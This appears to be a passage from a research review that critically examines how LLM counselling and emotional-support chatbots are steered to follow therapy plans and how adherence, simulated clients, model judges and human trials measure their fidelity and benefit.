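The comparison also seems to be based on only 20 sessions, although Zhang and colleagues say they averaged results over 100. Their smallest p-value for stage success, 1.91 × 10⁻⁶, is exactly the lowest their statistical test can produce with 20 pairs of sessions, and the average message counts would also fit 20 sessions. The advantage over random intentions was still statistically significant.

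### Why the success score favours the controller

The main weakness is that stage success uses the same score that triggers stage changes. A system with the controller stays in a stage until a reply scores at least 0.8 or the turns run out, and only that last reply counts toward stage success. The model with the whole protocol in its prompt controls its own stage changes, without access to the score.

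If every client reply had a 20% chance of passing, whatever the counsellor said, a controller that waited up to ten turns for a passing reply would end 89% of its stages on one. A model that moved on without access to the score would do so in only 20% of its stages, even though its counselling was no worse. The real gap between 0.48 and 0.78 must include some of this effect, and the published results do not show how much.

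The whole-protocol sessions were also at a disadvantage because they were limited to 50 counsellor messages, while the other versions could run longer. Their average was exactly 50, so every session must have reached the limit. Comparisons among the three versions with a controller are fairer because they share the same rules.

Reaching the end of the plan does not mean that the client achieved each goal, either. In a separate analysis that Zhang and colleagues ran with their chosen settings, 39% of stage changes happened because the stage reached its turn limit. They do not explain why the average completion score there was 0.68, well below the 0.85 in the main comparison. The version without intentions probably reached its limits more often. Its stage limits add up to 67 turns, and it averaged 64.5 messages with anxious clients, so it must have used nearly all its turns in most stages.

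### Goals reached and steps carried out

The completion score depends on the client's reply, so it measures whether the client appeared to reach the goal rather than the counsellor's adherence to the plan. A counsellor may barely start a stage and still complete it because the client happens to mention homework, or may explain the model perfectly and fail because the client is confused.

In one published example, from the stage for explaining the cognitive model, the counsellor asks how the client's thoughts about failure affect their emotions and behaviour. The client answers sensibly, and Zhang and colleagues treat the exchange as a success, but the counsellor has not explained anything. The list of intentions may be part of the reason. It draws on a longer list that Clara Hill helped to compile, but leaves out that list's "give information". A chatbot told to clarify or to identify feelings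 will tend to ask another question when the plan calls for teaching.

The simulated client also has an advantage over a real one, because its prompt names the current stage. It is not given the completion score, but it can fit its answers to the stage, such as the agenda or the homework.

Zhang and colleagues also report larger falls in distress for anxious clients than with several simpler chatbots. They compare the client's distress at the start with its lowest point in the session. This measure favours long sessions, because each extra message is another chance of a low reading, and the simpler chatbots' sessions had about 26 fewer client messages. With depressed clients, distress fell most with a plain counselling prompt, and none of the differences was significant.

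Six mental health experts reviewed 18 DeepSAGE conversations, three each. They agreed that two thirds of the conversations resembled real counselling, and rated half positively for recognisable processes such as reflection and clarification. They also noticed too many questions, stock validation phrases, and solutions offered before the counsellor had properly acknowledged the client's feelings. The experts did not review conversations from the other versions, so their ratings cannot show whether the controller or the policy improved the counselling. In a better test, reviewers would read transcripts from every version, without the stage labels, and identify which steps the counsellor had carried out.

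### Clients who do not go along

The choice of simulated client can determine a study's result. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbot counsellors on 83 client profiles drawn from conversations with real smokers. The researchers told one counsellor to be persuasive and confrontational, the opposite of what motivational interviewing recommends. The goal was for the client to commit to a step towards quitting.

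The confrontational counsellor still succeeded 89% of the time with ordinary simulated clients, which had the full profile from the start. The researchers then built Evoke-Sim, a client that passes through stages. It must voice a reason to change and a reason not to, then talk mostly in favour of change, before it can commit. It reveals personal details only when the counsellor asks for them, and ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for commitment too soon.

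| Counsellor | Ordinary client: goal reached | Evoke-Sim: goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Motivational interviewing prompt | 94% | 23% |
| Same prompt, plus the simulator's signals | 100% | 99% |

The first column of results is a problem for research that relies on ordinary simulated clients. Even the worst counsellor passes with these clients nine times out of ten, so we can learn little from the test about the better ones.

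Evoke-Sim's own results need more caution. Its rules make the client refuse or defend smoking whenever the counsellor breaks the principles of motivational interviewing, so the 0% follows almost directly from those rules. The best counsellor also received information from the simulator about the client's stage that no counsellor would have with a real person. The simulated clients still made things up. According to a model judge, 47% of Evoke-Sim's messages contained facts missing from the visible profile, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for the real smokers.

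### What model judges reward when a client resists

*When Clients Stop Following*, a study from June 2026, uses the term "counselor-following" for the same problem. Simulated clients often resist for a few turns, then accept whatever the counsellor proposes, which looks like progress. To prevent this, the researchers gave each client a diagram of beliefs that can trigger resistance, such as the belief that people offer comfort only out of pity. The client argues or withdraws if the counsellor's approach seems to confirm the belief, but may cooperate if the approach contradicts it.

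Four therapists rated these simulated clients as fairly realistic. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the client, its resistance scored 3.87 out of 5 for matching the intended type and 3.96 for suitable timing and strength.

The researchers then ran 19 counsellor models with 30 resistant clients and also had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sessions. General-purpose models scored highest on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, led by GPT-5.4 at 9.33, while most specialised counselling models from other groups scored below 6. But when clients resisted, the general-purpose models explained psychology and asked for information instead of addressing the resistance. Clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns. The researchers conclude that the judge rewarded fluency and avoidance.

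This is plausible, and it matters when testing a plan because a chatbot could score well by avoiding each difficult stage as soon as the client objected. But low resistance does not prove avoidance, because a skilful counsellor also gives clients less reason to resist. The researchers interpret the measure inconsistently. They treat resistance in 26% of turns as a sign of avoidance by GPT-5.4, but call 23% moderate for one version of their own system, STREAMS.

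The human ratings are also weaker evidence against the judge than they appear. Therapists rated six of the 19 models, and none of those six was a general-purpose model working alone, so the ratings cannot show whether the judge overrated GPT-5.4. The version of STREAMS that the therapists ranked first also had the judge's highest Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale score among the six. The evidence for avoidance therefore comes mainly from the counts of what the models did when clients resisted.

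### Controlling the mix of strategies over a session

DeepSAGE's plan is a fixed order of stages, while *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims for a balance of moves across a motivational interviewing session. One language model plays the client, based on a symptom questionnaire and a short life story. A second reads the recent exchange and chooses a code for the therapist's next move, such as a reflection or an open question, and a third writes the therapist's message. The second model usually chooses a reflection when the client speaks in favour of change and an open question when the client is reluctant.

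Meng and colleagues measured adherence by comparing the session with a target mix of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input such as information or advice, and 5% other moves. If *p*ᵢ is a move's share of the session and *q*ᵢ its target share, then in its usual form the score is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)).

A perfect match scores 100%. A session with half reflections, half questions and nothing else scores 71%.

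When GPT-5-Nano wrote the dialogue, adherence was 80.9% with selected codes and 64.2% without them. The codes therefore improved the balance over the session. This gain came from greater variety rather than more reflections, since the ratio of reflections to questions was higher without the codes (5.3 compared with 3.6).

A session-wide mix is a loose plan. Like other comparisons of overall shares, the score doesn't account for timing, so a therapist who asked every question in the first five minutes and reflected for the rest of the hour could score 100%. It also doesn't measure differences within a category, such as whether questions are open or closed. Only 6.9% of GPT-5-Nano's questions were open, although the researchers' target was more than 70%.

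Two experts rated Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 the most empathetic of the six models tested, at 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, but other models kept closer to the mix. Llama and Phi-4 scored only 53% for adherence, and Llama asked about ten questions for every reflection. Both models asked mostly open questions, which may have mattered more to the experts than the overall balance.

Meng and colleagues also found that model judges' adherence ratings barely matched those of experts, a problem that is easier to interpret than the one in the resistance study. The two experts agreed well with each other on adherence in 120 dialogues (kappa 0.79), but their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.1 with GPT-5-Nano's and 0.17 with GLM-5's. The judges matched the experts better on whether a session made progress, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.54.

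### Several strategies in one turn

A plan with one strategy per turn is easy to check, but supporters sometimes combine strategies in one message. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, published in April 2026, reports that 17.7% of supporter messages in the 1,300-conversation version of ESConv use two or more strategies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B either to use a single strategy, to write a multi-strategy message all at once, or to add one strategy at a time and determine when to stop. They then ran 130 conversations with GPT-5 as the seeker. GPT-5 also judged after every turn whether the seeker's distress had eased enough to count as a success.

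| Version | Success within ten turns |
|---|---|
| Single strategy | 13.85% |
| Several strategies, written at once | 17.69% |
| Several strategies, one at a time | 16.15% |
| Written at once, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 34.62% |
| One at a time, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 40.00% |

Allowing several strategies added only three to five successful conversations out of 130. The larger gains came with the added reasoning and reinforcement learning. The single-strategy version lacked these, so comparing 13.85% with 40% is a poor measure of the value of combining strategies. The best version used more than one strategy in only 7.7% of its messages when continuing ESConv conversations.

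GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model all scored zero on the success measure as supporters, far behind a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. It seems unlikely that they were useless at emotional support. The smaller models had learned from ESConv how supporters end a conversation, which may have made it easier for GPT-5 to judge the seeker's problem resolved. Human annotators also preferred a different multi-strategy system from the one that did better in the simulation. They gave the version that wrote everything at once an average rank of 1.66, compared with 2.00 for the version with the 40% success rate.

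The study offers a useful way to score adherence when a plan allows combinations. The method counts the changes needed to turn one list of strategies into another, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If the plan is "reflect, suggest" and the chatbot reflects, asks a question and then suggests, one deletion makes the lists match and the score is 0.67. The study used this score to compare the model's choices with ESConv's labels, but a developer could use it to compare the assigned list with the strategies a coder finds in the reply.

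### Learning when to change strategy

The Affective Flow model from Zou and colleagues learns how strategies should change by exploring where they lead, rather than following a fixed order of stages. From a given point in a conversation, one language model writes replies under different strategies, another plays the seeker, and a third rates the supporter's replies. The ratings cover empathy, information, naturalness and strategic effectiveness, which counts double. The search extends up to three steps beyond each choice, so a question can score higher for making later advice more useful.

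The training objective treats this credit as a flow through a branching tree. In the exact mathematical solution, the probability of choosing strategy *a* at a given point is

P(*a*) = (total reward of the endings that follow *a*) / (total reward of all endings from that point).

If the endings that follow a question have a total reward of 6 and those that follow a suggestion have a total of 2, the model should ask a question 75% of the time. It should still make a suggestion the other 25% of the time, which helps preserve variety. But because the rule adds up rewards, a strategy with many mediocre endings can be chosen more often than one with a single excellent ending.

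Training on whole paths appears to help. On ESConv, the F1 score for predicting the labelled strategy fell from 63.6 to 55.1 without the flow rule, and to 47.5 without feedback on intermediate steps. Zou and colleagues also plotted the strategies by turn. As in the human conversations, the model moved from exploring the problem towards action, and it kept using all eight strategies. Human raters preferred the model's replies in 48.5% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and the rest were ties.

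These accuracy figures are not comparable with others for ESConv because Zou and colleagues evaluated on an expanded version of the conversations, which was probably easier to predict. GPT-4o scored 58.4% on that version, while GPT-4 matched human supporters only 22.1% of the time in Kang and colleagues' test. Zou and colleagues' planner learned entirely from simulated seekers, so it may share the bias that Huang and colleagues found in other planners.

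### When to leave the plan

DeepSAGE can only move forward through its stages. If a client still does not understand the cognitive model after ten turns, the controller goes on to apply it. A person would slow down, try another explanation or return to a concern the client raised earlier.

The danger is greater when a client says something no stage anticipates. Zhang and colleagues inserted messages about self-harm, abuse, psychosis-like experiences and medical emergencies into the session, along with requests for a diagnosis or medication and signs of dependence on the chatbot. In every case, the policy selected "identify maladaptive cognitions". One message reads, "My partner shoved me last night and I'm scared to go home." The example question for that intention is "What thought suggests things will go wrong?" Asking this client that question would treat a realistic fear as a thinking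 error.

None of the seven intentions involves checking whether the person is safe or referring them to human help, so more training on the same intentions would not fix this problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say nobody should deploy the system with real users in its current form.

A safer design would check each message before it reaches the controller and suspend the plan when necessary. If the user is in immediate danger, the chatbot should ask about their safety and direct them to emergency or crisis services. If the user requests medication, it should clearly refuse and provide a referral, after which the session might continue. If the user shows ordinary resistance, it may only need to go back a stage. The check could miss an emergency or abandon the session whenever someone sounds sad, so a test needs messages from users in danger and from users who are distressed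 but safe.

Adherence scores need a matching exception, or a chatbot that stops the homework discussion to ask whether someone is safe will lose marks, and training on those scores will teach it to continue the discussion instead. DeepSAGE's appendix describes a safety protocol that bypasses the policy when the system detects severe risk. But the published test passed the dangerous messages straight to the policy, so it gives no evidence that the bypass works.

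## Studies with human users

Human users lose interest, ask unexpected questions and close the app halfway through, which simulated clients seldom do unless programmed to. Only human users can show whether a conversation leaves someone feeling better. But many studies with human users measure adherence poorly, because they rely on users' opinions of the chatbot, and the users have never seen the plan it was supposed to follow.

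### Four chatbots and one script

In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) collected users' opinions and measured how much of the plan each chatbot carried out. Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier comparison of expert and lay ratings. Their chatbots encouraged people to be more physically active, a milder goal than relieving distress.

Fifteen people with degrees in psychology wrote the script, which has 1,876 utterances on 26 topics, such as setting a goal or dealing with all-or-nothing thinking. Each topic is a tree in which the client's answer determines what comes next. In one, the therapist asks the client to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they are of reaching tomorrow's step goal. If the client answers 7, the therapist asks why it is a 7 and not a 5. If the client can't think how to raise the number, the therapist offers tips.

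In the first study, 43 people each tried four chatbots, in varying order, and rated each one straight afterwards:

- The rule-based chatbot could send only lines from the script.
- The plain chatbot was GPT-4o with a prompt that named and defined the topic. It had no script.
- The fine-tuned chatbot was GPT-4o after training on the scripts. Its prompt was the same as the plain chatbot's, so it had to reproduce the script from memory.
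- The prompted chatbot was GPT-4o with the topic's script in its prompt.

The prompted chatbot's instructions limit its next step as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and finds its place in the tree.
2. It considers only the options one level below that place, and leaves deeper branches alone until it has chosen a path.
3. It picks the option that best fits the client's last message and words it to suit the client.
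4. If no option fits, it adapts its reply but stays close to the current branch.

After the reply "maybe a 7", the model should ask about the 7 before it offers any tips. Sun and colleagues write that the model received only the valid next options at each turn, but their published template puts every branch of the topic in the prompt. If they used the template as printed, keeping the steps in order depended entirely on the model following its instructions.

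The table shows the share of the script's therapeutic questions that each chatbot asked, and users' average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Linguistic quality | Empathy | Perceived adherence to motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.81% | 3.66 | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 12.62% | 3.76 | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| Fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.24% | 3.60 | 2.94 | 3.31 |
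| Prompted with the script | 96.42% | 3.95 | 3.07 | 3.74 |

The prompted chatbot asked almost as many of the scripted questions as the rule-based one, which could not depart from the script. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting here, although it beat every prompt layout in Madani and colleagues' experiment. But their models learned general strategies, whereas the fine-tuned model here had to recall particular questions from a script that the prompted chatbot could read.

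The plain chatbot was given only the topic, not the experts' questions, so its 12.62% is best understood as a baseline for the share of those questions that GPT-4o asks by coincidence.

Users gave the rule-based and plain chatbots the same score for perceived adherence, 3.13, although the rule-based chatbot asked nearly all the scripted questions and the plain one asked about an eighth of them. The questionnaire explains much of this, because it includes items such as "The chatbot helped me feel hopeful about changing my behavior", which people can answer without knowing what motivational interviewing is. They were rating how much the conversation helped them, and both chatbots had weaknesses there. Users liked the rule-based chatbot's step-by-step guidance but disliked its preset replies, and some found the plain chatbot vague or off topic.

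*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that users' acceptability ratings are not necessarily linked to fidelity or clinical improvement. The two scores of 3.13 illustrate the point about fidelity.

Two other comparisons in the table are more encouraging for scripts. The prompted and rule-based chatbots asked nearly the same questions, but users rated the prompted one 0.61 points higher for perceived adherence, so how a chatbot delivers the questions matters. The prompted chatbot again scored 0.61 points higher than the plain one, which used the same model without the script. The script also contained the experts' advice and examples, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

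Each difference between the chatbots is less certain than it looks judging by its p-value alone. Sun and colleagues compared the rule-based chatbot with each of the three others on eight measures and do not mention correcting for the number of tests. If all the chatbots were equally good, about one of the 24 tests would still be significant by chance at the usual 0.05 level.

### Ten days with less of the script

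Writing full dialogue trees takes experts a long time, so the researchers tried a method that requires less expert work. They call the full-script method *script-aligned generation* and the lighter one *script-strategy aligned generation*. The lighter method makes two model calls per turn. The first predicts whether the next message should be a question, a reflection, advice or a combination of these. The second writes the message, paraphrasing an expert's line for questions and advice but composing reflections freely, because the researchers consider reflections less risky.

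This version needs no branching tree, and its 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice amount to 37.5% of the scripted utterances. Experts therefore have less text to write, but the researchers did not measure how long the experts worked, and good questions may well take longer to write than the reflections this version leaves out.

In the second study, 21 people used a phone app for ten days. Everyone spent five days with the rule-based chatbot and five with a language model, in varying order. The language model had the full script for one group and the partial script for the other. The table gives the average ratings.

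| Measure | Full script | Partial script | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 3.84 | 3.83 | 0.97 |
| Empathy | 3.54 | 3.70 | 0.63 |
| Perceived adherence | 3.83 | 3.90 | 0.73 |
| Bond with the chatbot and belief that it can help | 3.87 | 3.83 | 0.73 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the partial script performed comparably. The averages are close, but nobody used both of these chatbots, so the comparison is between two groups of about ten people. A high p-value means only that the study did not detect a difference, and with groups this small it would have missed all but a large one.

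If the groups had ten and eleven members and the published standard deviations describe differences between people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in perceived adherence (partial script minus full script) runs from about −0.4 to +0.6 points. In the same study, the full-script chatbot beat the rule-based one by 0.45 points. The results are compatible with a partial script that is clearly better than the full one, or one that loses nearly all of the full script's advantage over the rule-based chatbot.

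To establish equivalence, researchers first decide how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the plausible range of differences lies entirely within that limit. With a tolerance of 0.25 points and ratings as varied as these, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the two chatbots were identical.

The behavioural results are also weak. Motivation to exercise rose from 3.74 to 4.13 with the full script and to 4.14 with the partial one, but also rose to 4.07 with the rule-based chatbot. Daily steps increased with both language models and tended to fall with the rule-based chatbot. The researchers plot these averages without reporting a statistical comparison. In a group of ten, one person's extra 10,000 steps would raise the day's average by 1,000.

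More basically, the second study does not report how many scripted questions each chatbot asked. This count matters because the partial-script chatbot had more freedom to drop or alter the questions, and the published prompt for its second step does not show where the experts' questions go. The claim that it kept to the therapy as well as the full-script chatbot therefore depends on users' ratings, which in the first study did not distinguish 98.81% adherence from 12.62%.

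### A breakup chatbot with milestones

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a larger trial involving real distress. It tested *overit*, a chatbot that aims to help people reconsider painful beliefs about a breakup, such as "I'm not good enough", in a single conversation of about 20 minutes. The conversation has four phases: hearing what happened, finding and examining a belief, considering other interpretations, and putting into words what has changed.

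Each turn makes two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. One call writes the reply and receives instructions for the current phase only. The other reads the last three exchanges and checks five milestones:

1. The conversation has identified a core limiting belief.
2. The chatbot has challenged that belief.
3. The user has genuinely considered a different interpretation.
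4. The user has expressed a new insight or a shift in perspective.
5. The conversation has reached a natural close.

Menzel and colleagues separated the calls because a model told in one prompt to both comfort someone and challenge their beliefs tends to only comfort them. Models also follow each instruction less reliably when a long prompt contains many at once.

The milestones control the conversation less than the design might suggest. Phases advance mainly by turn count, up to a limit of 18 turns, and only the first milestone can delay the next phase. The milestone results are included in the next prompt and may influence the reply, but a user who never considers another interpretation will still reach the final phase, where the chatbot is instructed to ask what feels different. By contrast, DeepSAGE, the eleven-stage system tested on simulated clients, stayed in each stage until it received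 a passing answer or the stage ran out of turns.

The researchers recruited 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom and randomly assigned 121 to the chatbot and 133 to a control group that only filled in surveys. They measured breakup distress with a 16-item questionnaire scored from 16 to 64. Both groups started at about 36.

| Follow-up | Average fall with chatbot | Average fall with surveys only | Effect size (*d*) |
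|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 points | 3.68 points | 0.70 |
| About 36 days | 9.84 points | 7.26 points | 0.26 |

The figures cover people who answered each follow-up. In the main analysis, which also used the starting scores of those who dropped out, the chatbot's advantage at 7 days was 5.36 points (95% confidence interval 3.03 to 7.69). By the later follow-up, the control group had made up much of the difference. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which fits these numbers well.

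The effect size of 0.70 is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of people's *changes* in distress. Dividing by the spread of their starting scores, another common choice, gives about 0.5. About a third of participants missed the 7-day survey, which could make the result too favourable if people who disliked the conversation were more likely to drop out. The average breakup was nearly 18 months old, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

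For anyone interested in steering, the main limitation is that the comparison group did not talk to anyone. The chatbot's users spent 20 minutes describing their breakup, received kind responses, and saw their distress score presented as a "recovery score". Any of this might have helped without the four phases. Menzel and colleagues say that the next trial should compare *overit* with a supportive chatbot that does not follow the protocol.

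In an exploratory analysis, 61.7% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight right after the session, compared with 19.3% of the control group. People who reported one improved by about 4 points more than those who didn't, and in a statistical model, insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. These results fit the idea that the plan's fourth milestone matters, but people who already felt better after the session may also have been more inclined to say that they had learned something.

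The paper reports no check of the transcripts for fidelity, and no figures for how many conversations reached each milestone. The second call must have produced the milestone data for every session. With these data, the researchers could have shown how often the chatbot challenged a belief, and whether users who reached more milestones improved more. People would need to check a sample, since the same model wrote the replies and judged the progress. Users' complaints suggest also checking the transcripts for problems such as long replies and several questions in one message.

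### Does closer adherence bring better outcomes?

Neither project can show whether closer adherence to the strategy helps users more. Sun and colleagues' first study compared chatbots that differed greatly in adherence, but its only measure of benefit was how people felt after a brief chat. The breakup trial had a proper outcome measure but did not measure adherence.

Psychotherapy researchers have looked for a link between adherence and outcome for decades. An early meta-analysis by Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) combined 32 samples. Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) covered seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy, and a meta-analysis by Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) covered therapy for children and adolescents. The review by Power and colleagues, cited at the start, summarises the earlier results alongside its own. The table gives correlations, with "n.s." for those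 that were not statistically significant.

| Review | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | n.s. | 0.24 |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.096 | n.s. |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignore shared therapists | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that account for shared therapists | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

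The one significant correlation for adherence is only 0.096, so adherence would account for less than 1% of the differences in how young patients fared (0.096² ≈ 0.009). A 2025 meta-analysis, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, makes the same point. It also found no sign that adherence affected how humanistic therapy compared with other kinds.

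*Does technique matter?* is more favourable to technique. It pooled studies of how much therapists used particular techniques and found that the use of psychodynamic techniques, which explore unconscious feelings and past relationships, correlated with outcome at 0.286. For cognitive-behavioural techniques, the correlation was 0.088 and not significant. However, a therapist might use a technique often because the patient responds well to it, so frequent use is not the same as following a plan.

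These reviews cast doubt on the assumption that a chatbot will help people more if it follows its planned strategy more closely. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence* presumes, "with good evidence", that fidelity is related to efficacy. That is defensible if fidelity includes skill, but the pooled evidence linking adherence alone to efficacy is thin.

Chance does not explain most of the variation among Power and colleagues' adherence results, so adherence may still help in some treatments and do nothing, or even harm, in others. A simple correlation also misses a curved relationship. If patients do best with therapists who mostly follow the plan but sometimes depart from it, therapists who follow it carelessly or rigidly will have worse results, and the correlation could be close to zero. Therapists may also follow the plan more closely when a patient is struggling, which would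 make adherence look less useful than it is.

Chatbot researchers can avoid the last problem by assigning adherence at random. One group could talk to a model that follows the planned strategy at every turn. Another could talk to the same model with, say, a third of the strategies replaced by others that are equally warm and equally long. Any difference in outcome would then come from following the plan. The test would be fair only if the plan were sensible.

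Such a trial would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10 between adherence and outcome. The breakup trial had 79 chatbot users at its 7-day follow-up, enough to reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.3 or more. Even if Menzel and colleagues had published their milestone data, a null result would not have ruled out a weaker one.

### Fidelity checks in trials and in deployed services

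The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built, in 2025. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users' symptoms improved significantly. They said they could trust the chatbot and communicate with it about as well as with a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

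Heinz and colleagues studied Therabot's feasibility, acceptability and effectiveness, using symptoms and user experience. These can be measured without checking whether the chatbot carried out any particular technique. The improvement is good evidence that access to Therabot helped compared with waiting, but it doesn't show which parts of Therabot's behaviour a developer should copy.

Much of the field has weaker evidence than this. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of interventions using language-model chatbots had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. Many chatbots also lack a stated plan, so raters have no standard for judging their fidelity. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, found that only 6 of 20 studies of generative chatbots explicitly adopted a psychological theory.

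Some recent projects check fidelity before testing with people. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, the ethics board approved testing with artificial users as a step before testing with people, because nobody had yet evaluated the chatbot's fidelity. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan and do rewarding activities. The study collected ratings of 48 sessions on 14 components of the treatment, each from 0 to 6, with 3 as the threshold for satisfactory delivery. Separate ratings are useful because a chatbot could get a decent average while always leaving out one essential component.

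*TherapyGym* (2026) argues that therapy chatbots should meet the two standards that clinical researchers apply to therapists, fidelity and safety. It scores fidelity with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and uses an automated judge's feedback to train the chatbot. As with ESCA, a developer who both scores and trains a chatbot this way needs a separate measure to test the result.

Rating sessions by hand is slow, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) uses 102 sessions from a trial in which one human therapist gives some people cognitive behavioural therapy and others only supportive contact. If the automated fidelity score works, it should be higher for the 57 therapy sessions than for the 45 supportive ones. Because the same therapist runs both kinds of session, a difference between therapists' styles cannot explain a gap in scores.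 But the test is fairly easy. A score based only on the vocabulary of cognitive therapy could pass it without distinguishing good sessions from clumsy ones.

Chatbot developers could run the same test by giving one model two sets of instructions. They could make the test harder by adding a third version that uses the right vocabulary but skips the techniques.

For services already in use, high user ratings are again not a measure of fidelity. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* notes that reported scores for users' bond with three commercial chatbots, Woebot, Wysa and Tess, are comparable to those for human therapists, but these scores measure how users feel about the chatbot. The paper also cites simulations in which vulnerable users talked to popular character-based chatbots, and 34.4% of the interactions led to measurable deterioration. That result measures harm to simulated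 people, so it doesn't show how closely a service follows a plan with its real users either.

An audit would need more than transcripts to show this, because transcripts don't record the strategy the system assigned at each turn. Companies would have to store that assignment with each message, along with the model version, because an update could change how well the chatbot follows its plan even if the plan stayed the same. They would also need users' permission to share some very private conversations.
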